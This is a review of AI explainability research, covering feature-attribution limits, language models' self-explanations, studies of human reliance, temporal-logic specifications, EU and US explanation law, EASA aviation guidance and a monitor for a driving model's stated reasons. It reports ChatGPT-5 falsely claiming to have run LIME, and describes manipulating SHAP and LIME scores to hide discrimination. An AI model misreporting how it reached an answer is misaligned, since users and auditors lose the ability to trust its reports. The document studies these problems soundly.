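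This is a worst-case result, and the scores might be more reliable for the networks people actually train. So Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of them tabular and three made up of images. They used the scores to predict whether raising an input would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and simple gradients, which describe the model only near the case being explained, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, every method was about as good as guessing, although SHAP's scores there were rough approximations.

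People use SHAP to predict the effect of a change, though a defender could argue that it was never meant for that. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials that took Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on the trial's measure of patient survival. The theorem means that this inference isn't valid in general.

Their own suggestion is to run the model on changed inputs and see how the output changes. If the output can't change faster than a known rate, one can calculate how many runs are enough. They give the example of testing whether changing the inputs by up to 5% can change the output by more than 1%. By their formula, five runs detect this with 92% probability for one input, but it takes about 20,000 runs for ten inputs that may change together.

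*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a computer-checked proof that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of all the inputs can be both faithful to each model and stable when an engineer retrains it. For example, if two speed sensors almost always agree, two equally accurate networks could rely on different sensors, and a faithful ranking would differ between them. Cost weights have a related problem, since many sets of weights can fit the same controller.

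### Deliberate deception

A company may also want its explanations to mislead. *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that the owner of a model that discriminates by race or sex can make its LIME and SHAP scores look harmless, and that LIME is easier to fool. Researchers have since proposed defences, such as *SHLIME* (2025). Somebody has to build the model for this purpose, so the attack isn't evidence that scores usually hide bias. But it is a serious objection to using scores in an audit, where the owner may have a reason to cheat and scores are no safer from manipulation than a written justification.

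### Language models that score their own inputs

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, compared language models' explanations of their own decisions with explanations that other programs computed. The task was to decide whether two records describe the same thing, such as a camera listed by two shops. They used Claude Sonnet 4.6, ChatGPT-5 and Llama 3.1-8B on ten datasets.

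Each model had to answer yes or no, score every part of the records for its influence on the answer, and suggest a change to the records that would reverse the answer. For a Nikon D850 and a Nikon D750, a model might give "D850" a score of 0.8 and suggest changing it to "D750". The comparison methods got their scores and changes by rerunning the language model on many altered records. One of them, LEMON, is a version of LIME.

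To test the scores, the researchers removed the highest-scoring 10% of the parts, then 20%, and so on up to 90%, and measured how well the model still matched records. If the scores are faithful, performance should collapse early, which gives a low result on their scale. To test the suggested changes, they made them and asked the model again:

| Test | Language models' own explanations | Explanations computed by altering the records |
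|---|---|---|
| Removing whole fields (lower is better) | 0.15 to 0.32 | Below 0.1 |
| Removing single words (lower is better) | 0.13 to 0.31 | Below 0.1 |
| Changes to whole fields that reversed the answer | 63% to 81% | 82% to 100% |

The gap was smallest when Claude's instructions included ten worked examples and it suggested changes to whole fields. Those changes came within six percentage points of one of the comparison methods. The models' own scores also depended on how the researchers asked for them. For Claude and Llama, rankings from different prompts often agreed only weakly.

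The comparison somewhat favours the computed explanations, because methods that work by altering records naturally do well in a test that removes parts of records. One of them, CERTA, scored 100% for its changes, but this is unsurprising because it finds them by altering a record until the answer reverses. Its scores for whole fields and for single words also agreed only weakly with each other. These scores are better than the language models' scores, but they don't fully explain how the models decide.

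Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had calculated their scores. None had run a formal method, but ChatGPT-5 usually said it had run LIME and quoted the correct formulas, including the weight exp(−D²/σ²). In other replies, it called the numbers "illustrative placeholders". Claude described a rule of thumb inspired by LIME and said that it hadn't run the full method. Llama named different methods for different records. ChatGPT-5's formulas were an unfaithful rationale, and a user could easily have found them more convincing than plain words.

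Computed explanations take more computing because they require running a language model many times, while the model can explain itself in the same reply as its answer. Teofili and colleagues reduced the computing needed by using the model's own scores as guesses. Their method, ELLMER, collects the highest-scoring parts from three differently worded requests, keeps the most frequent ones, and alters only those. Its explanations were nearly as good as those from the full methods. According to the detailed results, it processed between a tenth and a hundredth as much text, though the paper's summary puts the saving at up to a factor of ten.

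The language models' own scores were numbers too, so being numerical doesn't make an explanation faithful. The computed explanations did better because the programs had tested the effects of changes before reporting them. A claim in words can be tested too. For example, running the model once more shows whether it is true that "If the first record had D750 instead of D850, the model would call the cameras a match." Nobody can test a score of 0.8 for "D850" until someone says what it measures, such as the average effect over a stated background or a coefficient fitted to a stated set of variations.

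## Do people decide better with words, numbers or formulas?

An explanation can be faithful and still not help the reader. A helpful explanation leads people to accept an AI system's correct answers and overrule its mistakes, which researchers call *calibrated reliance*. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared rationales with probabilities. Rationales were far better for problems in words, while probabilities may be better for problems in pictures.

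### Problems in pictures and problems in words

In the picture experiment, 100 students each solved ten puzzles by choosing the missing image in a pattern of shapes. Twenty students had no help and got 24.6% right. The others saw an AI system's answer, which was correct for six puzzles and wrong for four. One group of 20 saw only the answer. The other three groups also saw a rationale, a heatmap of the parts of the image that affected the answer most, or the probability the system gave each option.

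All four groups got between 53.5% and 60.5% of the answers right, much better than the students without help, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. They differed more in how often they corrected the system's mistakes. Students with a rationale corrected 16.2% (13 out of 80), and students with probabilities corrected 37.5% (30 out of 80). If the kind of help made no difference, gaps this large among the four groups would arise by chance about 5.5% of the time. That is just above the usual limit of 5%, so the result is suggestive at best.

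The groups also saw different puzzles. The rationales came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and the probabilities came from DCNet, a network trained on this kind of puzzle. Cohen and colleagues had to choose the puzzles separately to give each group six right answers and four wrong ones. DCNet's mistakes may simply have been easier to spot.

The word experiment used ten logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for US law schools, and four new groups of 20 students. ChatGPT-5 supplied the answers, again with six right and four wrong. The main results of both experiments were:

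| Task | Help in addition to the AI's answer | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected the AI's wrong answers | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picture puzzles | Rationale | 84.2% | 16.2% | 57.0% |
| Picture puzzles | Probabilities | 75.8% | 37.5% | 60.5% |
| Logic questions | None | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Logic questions | Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
| Logic questions | Explanation by an expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
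| Logic questions | Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

The overall accuracy is a weighted average of the two columns before it, with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 because six out of ten answers were right. For rationales in the picture puzzles, it is 0.6 × 84.2 + 0.4 × 16.2 = 57.0%. Compared with students who saw probabilities, those who saw a rationale gained about 5 percentage points by accepting more right answers but lost about 8.5 by missing more mistakes.

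On the logic questions, ChatGPT-5's rationales clearly won. Students who read them were the only group to do better than ChatGPT-5 alone, which scored 60%. They still failed to correct more than half of its mistakes. (The paper prints exactly the same test result for accuracy and for corrected mistakes, which is probably a slip, but separate comparisons between the groups support the result for accuracy.)

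Cohen and colleagues suggest that a rationale works better when it has the same form as the problem. A reader can check an argument about a text directly against the text, but has to translate a sentence about a pattern of shapes back into shapes before checking it. This is plausible, but it can't be the whole reason, because the experts' explanations were also in words and helped much less.

The instructions to the models may also have mattered. Claude had to explain only the answer it thought best, while ChatGPT-5 had to write a sentence or two about each of the four options. Students may therefore have read something useful about the right answer even when ChatGPT-5 had chosen a wrong one. The probabilities also differed. DCNet often spread its probabilities over several options. ChatGPT-5 stated its confidence when asked, and it often gave wrong answers such high confidence that students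 couldn't tell from the number that the answer might be wrong. Cohen and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate these causes.

Another advantage of probabilities is that a program can act on them. Cohen and colleagues calculated that accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5% if a program had accepted DCNet's answer whenever its top two probabilities were more than 10 percentage points apart, and had otherwise kept the student's answer. The program would have rejected only 5% of DCNet's correct answers, whereas the students rejected about a quarter. It would have corrected slightly fewer mistakes than the students did, 31.2% instead of 37.5%. The calculation reuses the answers of 20 students on ten puzzles, so it is only a rough guide.

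### More convincing, but no more accurate

A third experiment by Cohen and colleagues measured the effects of the AI's answer and its explanation separately. For each picture puzzle, 27 students gave their own answer, then saw the AI's answer, and then saw a rationale or a heatmap. They could change their answer each time. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% after they saw the AI's answer and stayed about the same, at 48.8%, after they saw the explanation. Their confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, barely changed after the AI's answer (3.66 to 3.61) but rose to 3.81 after the explanation.

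*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues, 2026) examined whether persuasive wording makes this worse. The study recruited 320 people online. Half judged from a short table of facts, such as study time and absences, whether a pupil would pass a class. The other half judged whether a person earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw a prediction by GPT-4o, which was right roughly 70% of the time. Some saw only the prediction, and the others also saw an explanation GPT-4o had written in a neutral, mildly persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

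No style of explanation raised accuracy, and persuasive explanations didn't lower it, although the researchers had predicted they would. People followed GPT-4o's predictions more often with a neutral explanation than with none. Mildly persuasive explanations seemed to have a similar effect, and extremely persuasive ones a weaker one, perhaps because their exaggerated language put people off. Following GPT-4o more often didn't improve accuracy because the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones.

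Extremely persuasive explanations also made people slower to decide, even though timing began only after the whole text had appeared. A few extra seconds don't matter when someone predicts a school result, but they would for a driver deciding whether to take over from an automated car.

A difference between the tasks may explain why these results seem to conflict with those for the logic questions. A logic question contains enough information to prove the answer, so a careful reader can find the flaw in a bad argument, but nobody can prove from study time and absences that a pupil will pass. The participants could already see the facts in the table, so an explanation could only make one reading of them sound better. Numbers have a better record for forecasts like these. Marusich and colleagues cite earlier work, some of it their own, in which information about a model's uncertainty improved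 people's decisions, while explanations of its predictions usually didn't.

### Explanations that cite evidence

A rationale is easier to check if it refers to specific evidence. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a quiz tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, a team of players agreed on an answer, saw the answers of two AI teammates, each with a confidence score and an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The researchers recorded 1,440 of these decisions.

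In one question, players had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine in the periodic table. The answer is nitrogen, element 7, because boron is element 5 and fluorine is element 9. One AI teammate answered carbon with 93% confidence and the other answered nitrogen with 87%, so anyone who went by the scores would have chosen carbon. The explanation for carbon used the right method but got the arithmetic wrong, and a reader could see that error whether or not the explanation was faithful to the AI's reasoning. The players had already said nitrogen, and they kept their answer.

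Confidence scores were generally poor guides. When teams based a decision on them, they were right only 52.3% of the time. The systems came from different developers, so 93% from one didn't mean the same as 93% from another. Explanations that cited specific clues from the question were more useful, and teams with such explanations gave up wrong answers 12% more often. In one case, an AI teammate supported a team's own answer with 95% confidence. The team correctly switched to the other AI teammate's answer, which had only 80% confidence, because its explanation cited the question itself.

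Gor and colleagues then examined which features of an explanation predicted whether the AI's answer was correct, and which predicted whether players would choose it. Signs that the system had understood the question and reasoned coherently were good predictors of a correct answer. The players' choices depended more on superficial features, such as whether the explanation contained quotations or repeated words from the question. Only one feature, whether the explanation rested on evidence from the question, was among the six best predictors of both.

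This supports asking AI systems to cite evidence, with two reservations. The researchers observed the games without varying the explanations, so systems that cited clues may also have been better in other ways or had easier questions. And if people trust explanations with quotations whether or not the reasoning is sound, a system could learn to add quotations to bad arguments.

The players also gave too much weight to agreement. When they had a wrong answer and one of their AI teammates shared it, they failed to adopt the right answer in 64.5% of cases. Overall, the teams still went from 42.8% of answers right to 81.7%, slightly more than the 77.6% they would have got by always picking the better of their two AI teammates' answers. They also got better during the tournament at telling which teammate to believe, which suggests that people learn to use explanations partly by finding out afterwards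 who was right.

### Can people check a plan written in logic?

Formulas are more exact than rationales, and many researchers assume people can use them to check what a machine will do. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this assumption at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a US defence research centre, using signal temporal logic, a temporal logic with time limits and numerical thresholds. For example, G[0,30](gap ≥ 2) means the gap must be at least 2 at every moment from time 0 to time 30, and F[0,30](speed = 0) means the speed must be 0 at some moment in that period.

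The task was based on a game of capture the flag on a grid, in which a blue robot had to fetch a flag and bring it home without running into stationary red robots. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 maps, each with a set of rules for the blue robot, and had to decide whether a robot that obeyed the rules would always win. If not, they had to say whether the rules were impossible to obey or allowed the robot to lose.

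This is harder than it sounds. Suppose the rules require the robot to be at the flag at least once and at home at least once in the first 30 steps. Because the rules don't specify an order, a robot that starts at home has already met the second requirement, so it can walk to the flag, stay there and never win.

Participants were right 45% of the time on average. Guessing at random among the three possible answers would give about 33%, but answering "always wins" every time would have given about 50%, because half of the rule sets did guarantee a win.

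Siu and colleagues presented the rules as a formula, indented English text and a decision tree. People preferred the text, but their accuracy did not differ significantly between formats. MIT News (2023) quotes Siu as saying that accuracy was about 45% regardless of format. The symbols were therefore not the main difficulty. The rule sets were also short, with 17 to 49 symbols each.

People who were more familiar with formal methods, the branch of computer science that uses such logics, tended to score higher, but the link was weak and their scores varied widely. The 13 participants who knew the field well were very confident, whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly less confident when they were wrong. Siu and colleagues point out that experts often work with specifications at a higher level, for example to learn a system's properties, and may have little practice checking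 them by hand.

The most worrying errors were about rules that allowed the robot to lose. Participants got these wrong much more often than right, and usually did better with rules that guaranteed a win. Siu and colleagues think many people looked for one winning path and stopped when they found it. In a real safety check, people who did this would approve dangerous specifications.

The researchers also looked at 25 papers, published from 2012 to 2022, that claimed temporal logic makes systems interpretable. None had tested the claim on anyone but its own authors. Siu told MIT News that researchers mistakenly assume a formula is understandable because it has an exact meaning.

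In *STL* (Hurley, Paleja and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up with the same main title, the same laboratory tried to improve the result by asking some participants to draw paths before they answered. They had to draw three winning paths that obeyed the rules before saying that the rules guaranteed a win, or one losing path before saying that the rules didn't. One group got no feedback, another used a program that rejected any path that broke the rules, and a control group drew no paths.

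The control group was right 62% of the time, the group without feedback 66% and the group with feedback 67%. These differences could easily be due to chance. Drawing paths roughly doubled the time people spent. The overall figure of 65% can't be compared directly with the 45% in the first study, because this time there were only two possible answers, so guessing would give 50%. People were 15 percentage points better than guessing, compared with about 12 in the first study. Even this comparison is rough, because the rule sets were longer in the second study and the researchers left out eight people who had given up.

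The exercise may have failed because drawing three winning paths can't rule out a losing one. When the rules did allow a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn paths that obeyed the rules. They understood the rules well enough to follow them but hadn't looked for the one losing path that would have settled the question. One participant took the better approach of imagining that the robot was trying to get caught. Verification software for controllers similarly searches for an input that breaks a rule. Hurley and colleagues suggest that a program could show people paths that only just obey the rules, but they haven't tested this.

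People can still use formulas, and applying a rule to one case is much easier than foreseeing everything the rule permits. A driver can work out whether a gap of 1.6 seconds breaks the 2-second rule, but would find it hard to say whether a car that always obeys the rule can still crash. Siu and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people judged whether one given sequence of events satisfied a formula. These people were right more often, but they had all studied temporal logic and had only two answers to choose from.

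### Faith in numbers

People may also trust numbers they can't use. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in XAI*, showed videos of three robots to 96 students on a university AI course and 83 people with no background in AI or programming. The robots had to cross a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava to fetch supplies. All three acted identically, and only their commentary differed. The first gave reasons for its actions, for example that it had to wait for a gap between the boulders. The second only announced its actions, such as "I will stand still". The third displayed five unlabelled numbers.

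The numbers were the robot's estimates of how much reward each possible action would bring, and it always took the action with the highest estimate. The numbers were therefore the only commentary that showed what the decision depended on. The rationales came from a separate program that imitated how a person might explain the same action. Both groups still ranked the robot with the rationales highest overall, which is understandable because nobody had told them what the numbers meant.

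Surprisingly, the AI students ranked the robot that displayed numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its actions, even though they found the numbers harder to understand. Many took the numbers as a sign of a proper method behind the robot's behaviour, and some believed they could use them to find faults. A few worked out that each number belonged to an action. But the numbers didn't show why the robot expected more reward from one action than another, so they would have been of limited use for finding faults.

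The people without an AI background preferred the announcements to the numbers in most respects, but not when they judged the robot's intelligence. Some took their confusion as a sign of the robot's ability, and one considered it intelligent "because I could not understand" its output. ChatGPT-5's formulas for scores that it had never calculated could impress readers in the same way.

Ehsan and colleagues asked people to rank the robots, not to make decisions with their help, so the experiment doesn't show that numbers lead to worse decisions. It also used numbers without labels, which is an extreme case. In Cohen and colleagues' picture puzzles, each probability appeared next to its option, and students rated the probabilities as clearer than the rationales. Still, the AI students' reaction suggests that developers may overestimate how much anyone, including themselves, learns from a numerical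 display.

### Gist and detail

In *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US standards institute NIST, Broniatowski (2021) draws on fuzzy-trace theory to account for who needs which form of explanation. According to the theory, people store information in two ways at once: as exact detail, such as a 6% chance of rain, and as *gist*, which is what the detail means to them, such as "it almost certainly won't rain". When they decide, they prefer the simplest gist that still distinguishes their options.

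Broniatowski argues that designers should treat interpretation and explanation as separate requirements. When a car's engine warning light comes on, the driver needs an interpretation, which is that the car should go to a mechanic. The mechanic needs an explanation, which is that the car's software detected an irregular flow of fuel. Similarly, users who know their own field but not machine learning mostly need the gist, while developers who have to find and fix a fault need the mechanism.

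People who are good with numbers can get the gist of percentages that would confuse others. Experts rely on gist even more than beginners do, but their gist reflects more knowledge. Broniatowski gives the example of a program that answers a yes-or-no question correctly only 26.7% of the time. A beginner would rank it below a program that is right 52.4% of the time. An expert would see that the second program is hardly better than a coin toss, while the first would be right 73.3% of the time if you reversed its answers. The expert needs the exact figures to see this.

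Both words and numbers can convey either gist or detail. The English version of the rules in Siu and colleagues' experiment replaced the symbols with words but kept every detail, so readers still had to work out whether the robot could lose. A probability of 30% for the AI's preferred answer and 28% for the next quickly gives the gist that the system is unsure. The theory fits both results, but neither experiment was designed to test it. The most direct test of Broniatowski's advice would be to measure how good people are with numbers and then match the form of explanation to each person, which none of these researchers did.

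A gist can also leave out something the reader needed. In another of Broniatowski's examples, a system estimates a 5% to 10% chance that a patient's infection is bacterial and advises against antibiotics. The detailed explanation lists the symptoms and the weight of each. The gist is that antibiotics would almost certainly not help, could have unpleasant side effects and could harm others by promoting resistance. Most patients would find the gist much more useful. But 50 to 100 in every 1,000 such patients would have a bacterial infection, and Broniatowski accepts that an expert doctor might still prescribe antibiotics to an especially vulnerable patient. Whoever writes "almost certainly" has judged that 5% to 10% is small enough to ignore, and a doctor who sees only those words can't reconsider that judgement for a particular patient.

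## What do courts and safety regulators accept as an explanation?

An explanation that satisfies a customer can be useless to a safety regulator, or the other way round. A customer whose application a computer has rejected wants a reason clear enough to contest, and may need a law to get any reason at all. An aviation regulator deciding whether to approve a neural network wants to know whether it will fail rarely enough.

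### A refusal over ten euros a month

The main European ruling on the customer's side is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone company refused a woman known as CK a €10-a-month contract because the credit assessment company Dun & Bradstreet had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached that rating, Dun & Bradstreet gave her a score and told her that it had weighted certain social and demographic data about her equally. It refused to say more, citing trade secrets.

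The score Dun & Bradstreet gave CK indicated very good credit, so the explanation contradicted the refusal. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that CK had not received enough information. The City of Vienna, which had to enforce that ruling, then decided that Dun & Bradstreet had done its duty, although the company had told her nothing more.

CK went to court again, and the judges in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what information she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the mathematical formula, the value she got for each factor, and the ranges within which different data get the same value. It also included scores that the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the information. A mathematician could have recalculated her score from this list.

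The Court of Justice has held that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a company must explain the procedure and principles it "actually applied", so that the person affected can understand which of their data it used. It must do so even if the calculation is complex. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. For a credit profile, the Court suggested that it may be enough to tell people how far different data would have changed the result.

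Suppose an applicant needs 60 points and has 56, and each year at the same address adds 2. A formula with forty terms would not help most applicants. "With two more years at your address, you would have passed" is much more useful, and an applicant can dispute it if the company has the wrong moving date. The Court prefers an explanation in words like this one, but to write it truthfully, somebody has to change the address data and run the formula again.

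The ruling doesn't exclude all formulas. The short list of rules that Rudin proposed as a replacement for COMPAS would probably pass, because a reader can see which facts led to the prediction and which changes would reverse it.

If a company believes that a proper explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data, it has to give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in that case and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, and the Court ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

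### Article 86 and American credit law

The right that CK relied on applies to decisions based solely on automated processing. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions that a person makes based on an AI system's output. It entitles people to a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision seriously affects them and other EU law doesn't already give them that right. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Assessing people's creditworthiness is high-risk, as Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes. Cars and aircraft come under separate product rules, so a passenger couldn't use Article 86 to find out why a car braked.

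It is unclear when Article 86 starts to apply. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but amendments known as the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for Annex III systems to 2 December 2027, as Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI*, the new dates apply only to Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading it has applied since August 2026. However, the article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections. A lender could therefore argue that no system legally counts as high-risk, and nobody can use Article 86, until December 2027.

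In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles people to the specific reasons when a lender refuses them credit. This duty is in the statute itself, so it doesn't depend on the current regulator's guidance about AI. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, a lender can't just tell applicants that they failed to reach the required score. The official commentary requires the reasons to be factors the lender actually scored, but the lender can give a reason such as "length of residence" without explaining how it counted against the applicant. This is less helpful than the kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested, because the applicant doesn't learn what length of residence would have been enough.

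The commentary allows lenders to choose the main reasons in several ways, which can give different answers. A lender may compare the applicant's points with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for income and 5 for length of residence. If people who just passed averaged 25 and 13, the applicant's larger shortfall is in residence (8 points versus 5). If all applicants averaged 32 and 12, the larger shortfall is in income (12 points versus 7). Shapley values also depend on the choice of background cases. Both reasons would be true, but an applicant who heard only one of them might try to fix the wrong thing.

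### Could an invented reason pass?

An explanation that is easy to understand but misstates how the decision was made is legally inadequate in both the EU and the United States. The Court of Justice requires an explanation to give the principles actually applied, and the American commentary requires it to give the factors actually scored. The Court added that if Dun & Bradstreet's real assessment differed from the result it gave CK, the company has to explain the difference.

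In practice, such a rationale could easily pass. CK had reason to be suspicious only because her good score didn't fit the refusal. If Dun & Bradstreet had told her that she scored badly because she had moved recently, she would probably have believed it, true or not. The judges in Vienna warned that the right to an explanation would be useless if companies could give false information, and asked whether people must receive enough to check what they are told. The Court did not require this in its answer, although people do have a separate right to check that their own data are correct.

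The data protection authority is better placed to find out, because the GDPR lets it demand all the information it needs from a company. An inspector could put CK's data into the formula and check whether the score and the stated reason match the result. The expert's list, though the wrong explanation for CK, is close to what an inspector would need. This safeguard works only if somebody complains or the authority decides to investigate on its own.

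If a language model made the decision and wrote the reason, the inspector would have no short formula to recalculate and would have to change the applicant's data and run the model again, much as researchers do in hint tests. Those tests suggest that a lender could unintentionally break the rule by passing on a reason that omits what determined the decision.

A true answer can leave out what matters most. A company may correctly tell an applicant that two more years at the same address would have reversed a refusal, without saying that a change in the recorded sex would have reversed it too. The expert in CK's case named sex as an example of the data that might be involved. Applicants must be able to understand which data the company used, so they should learn if sex was included. But they might not learn how much it counted, which they would need to know to complain of discrimination.

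### What designers, investigators and pilots need

Aviation regulators have to consider several kinds of reader. In March 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning as Issue 02 of a concept paper. The paper defines explainability as the ability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information on how a system produces its results, with suitable detail and timing.

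Designers need the most detail, because they have to link the network's inputs to its outputs, look for remaining bias and check for unintended behaviour. EASA mentions methods such as pictures of what activates parts of an image network, and local approximations like LIME's. It also asks that the system indicate a confidence level, based on measurement or a calculation of uncertainty, and detect when conditions are outside those it was designed for.

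Accident investigators need a record detailed enough to reconstruct what happened. The equipment should automatically store the system's inputs and outputs in order, along with its interactions with the crew. On an aircraft, the memory has to survive a crash and keep the data for a long time without power. EASA doesn't require the system to give investigators a reason in words. Engineers could rerun the same version of the network on the recorded inputs to test their own theories about the cause.

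Explanations for pilots have to be clear and fit the time available. Before lowering the landing gear, a system should notify the crew, because this changes how the aircraft flies. In an emergency, the explanation can come afterwards. How much explanation pilots need also depends on what the system does. A better display of nearby traffic needs no new kind of explanation, but a system that recommends a diversion airport does, because the pilot has to judge the recommendation. For fully autonomous flights, EASA expects no explanation during operation, since nobody would be there to use it.

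EASA's guidance is weakest on faithfulness. EASA asks the applicant to ensure the "validity" of each explanation given to the user, but the guidance covers this in one sentence and suggests no way to show it. Its advice on choosing the length and timing of explanations is much more detailed. EASA also accepts reinforcing trust as a reason to explain a decision afterwards. That is risky, because experiments have found that explanations can make people more confident without making them more accurate. EASA does recognise that some explanations, such as a warning of a malfunction, should not increase trust.

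None of this was binding law in September 2026. In a conference paper that month, EASA (2026) listed NPA 2025-07, a set of detailed specifications from November 2025 that was still a proposal. AIN's *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025) reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, described the agency as moving towards requirements for specific areas of aviation. A new draft of the concept paper was open for comments until 12 August and, according to EASA (2026), adds advanced automation and reinforcement learning.

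### Whether a hazard is rare enough

A system also has to meet a safety target, however good its explanations are. In aviation, the worse the effect of a failure, the rarer it must be. For large aeroplanes, the usual limits are about one "major" failure per 100,000 flight hours, one "hazardous" failure per 10 million and one "catastrophic" failure per billion.

Engineers don't normally give ordinary software a failure rate. They calculate how often the hardware will fail, and rely on a strict development process to keep mistakes out of the code. A trained network can give a wrong answer even when its code contains no mistake. Where the safety assessment is quantitative, EASA therefore asks for a cautious estimate of how often the network will fail. One approach it describes starts from the error rate on the development data and allows for worse results on new data:

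error rate in operation ≤ error rate in development + generalisation gap

Suppose a network is wrong in 1 of 10,000 cases during development, and its error rate in operation is at most 2 in 10,000 higher. The estimated error rate is then 3 in 10,000, or 3 in a million if a separate check catches 99% of the errors. With one decision per flight hour, that would be acceptable if an error counts as a major failure, but it would be 30 times the limit for a hazardous failure and 3,000 times the limit for a catastrophic one.

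These figures are averages, and EASA warns applicants to account for that. If fog makes up 1% of cases and all the errors happen in fog, the network is wrong in 3% of foggy cases before the check. EASA therefore asks applicants to look for conditions where errors cluster, and either change the design or limit where the system may operate. It also acknowledges that researchers still need to work out how probabilities from machine learning fit into a safety analysis.

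Because of such gaps, EASA stated in 2024 that it would at first keep networks trained on labelled examples out of the two highest levels of criticality, where a failure could be catastrophic or hazardous. It cited limited experience and a lack of accepted methods for showing compliance with some requirements. Giving the pilot a clearer explanation would not remove either obstacle. Proofs like those for the ACAS Xu networks might help, since they cover inputs that were never tested, but a pilot couldn't learn from them why the system advised a left turn.

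An error rate would have been equally useless to CK. Even if Dun & Bradstreet had proved that it misjudges only one customer in 10,000, she could still have been that customer, and the figure would have given her no grounds to challenge her assessment. Conversely, a true and clear explanation of one successful manoeuvre provides almost no evidence of safety over the next 10 million flight hours.

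In some cases, a regulator may not need to examine the AI system itself. EASA suggests that an AI tool used by an approved aviation organisation may not need its own approval if someone fully and independently verifies its output. If the organisation relies on the output without such a check, the tool should be qualified to a standard that matches the risk.

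## Can words be tied to a model that a machine can check?

A customer needs a reason in words, while an inspector needs something to recalculate. One explanation could serve both if a machine could check each sentence the customer reads. Some researchers have worked on this by testing the words a system has written against its behaviour. Others start with fitted rules or a proof and have a language model describe them.

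### A driving model's reason as a specification

Yu and colleagues built a check of the first kind for Alpamayo 1.5, whose text may or may not affect where the car goes. Their monitor treats the text as a specification. If the text includes a lane change to the left, the path has to include one too, whether or not the text caused it.

This makes sense only if the text describes something the car should do. The researchers collected 150 pairs of text and path from a simulator that reconstructs real drives, and annotators judged the texts without seeing the paths. A text was reliable if it was right about the scene, proposed a safe manoeuvre and gave a reason that supported it. Fifty texts failed, and 43 of them made false or unsupported claims about the scene, such as placing a car from the next lane directly ahead. Of the texts about keeping to a lane, 61 of 75 were reliable, compared with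 16 of 42 about changing lanes. The researchers chose scenes for variety, so these rates don't describe ordinary driving.

The monitor is meant to automatically find the 26 of the 100 reliable texts that people had judged not to match the path. The simplest version translates the text and the path into a fixed list of actions and compares them. It found nine of the 26 and raised 13 false alarms. A second version gives the text and the path's coordinates to a judge, usually a language model, which rates the match from 1 to 5. A third also gives the judge the path's position relative to the lane.

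The usual score for such a detector is

F1 = 2 × hits / (2 × hits + false alarms + misses).

With Claude Opus 5.5 as the judge, coordinates alone gave 18 hits, 15 false alarms and 8 misses, for an F1 of 0.61 (36/59). Adding the lane raised F1 to 0.82 (42/51), with 21 hits, 4 false alarms and 5 misses. Across four judges, the range of F1 scores rose from 0.56–0.62 to 0.65–0.82.

One scene explains most of the gain. The text called for a nudge left around a rubbish bin, but the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of where the car had been pointing, so the judge reported a mismatch. The road curved right, however, and measured from the centre of the lane, the car had moved from 0.96 metres right to 0.54 metres left, which matched the text. Nobody can test "left" without first deciding what to measure it from. The researchers also adapted the judge's instructions and examples to the new data,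 which may account for part of the improvement.

The monitor still had trouble with "keep distance", because the judge received the car's speed but not the gap to the vehicle ahead. In one harmless case, a small judge model raised an alarm because the car had sped up from 9.26 to 10.21 m/s. If the gap were also an input, the check could be simple arithmetic.

### Why agreement doesn't make a path safe

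A mismatch is a useful warning. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe (27%), compared with two of the 74 matching ones (3%). The version with lane data flagged all seven, whichever judge it used. Even with the best judge, it also flagged 18 of the 91 safe paths.

No such monitor could catch the two unsafe paths that matched their texts, or five of the 15 unsafe paths in a second set from hazardous scenes. The text itself can also be dangerous. One text was an instruction to nudge left to overtake while another car was approaching in the opposite lane. A path that followed it would pass the check and might cause a head-on crash. Of the 17 unsafe paths among all 150 pairs, eight came with unreliable texts, which people had removed before the monitor was tested. On the road, such texts would have to be removed automatically.

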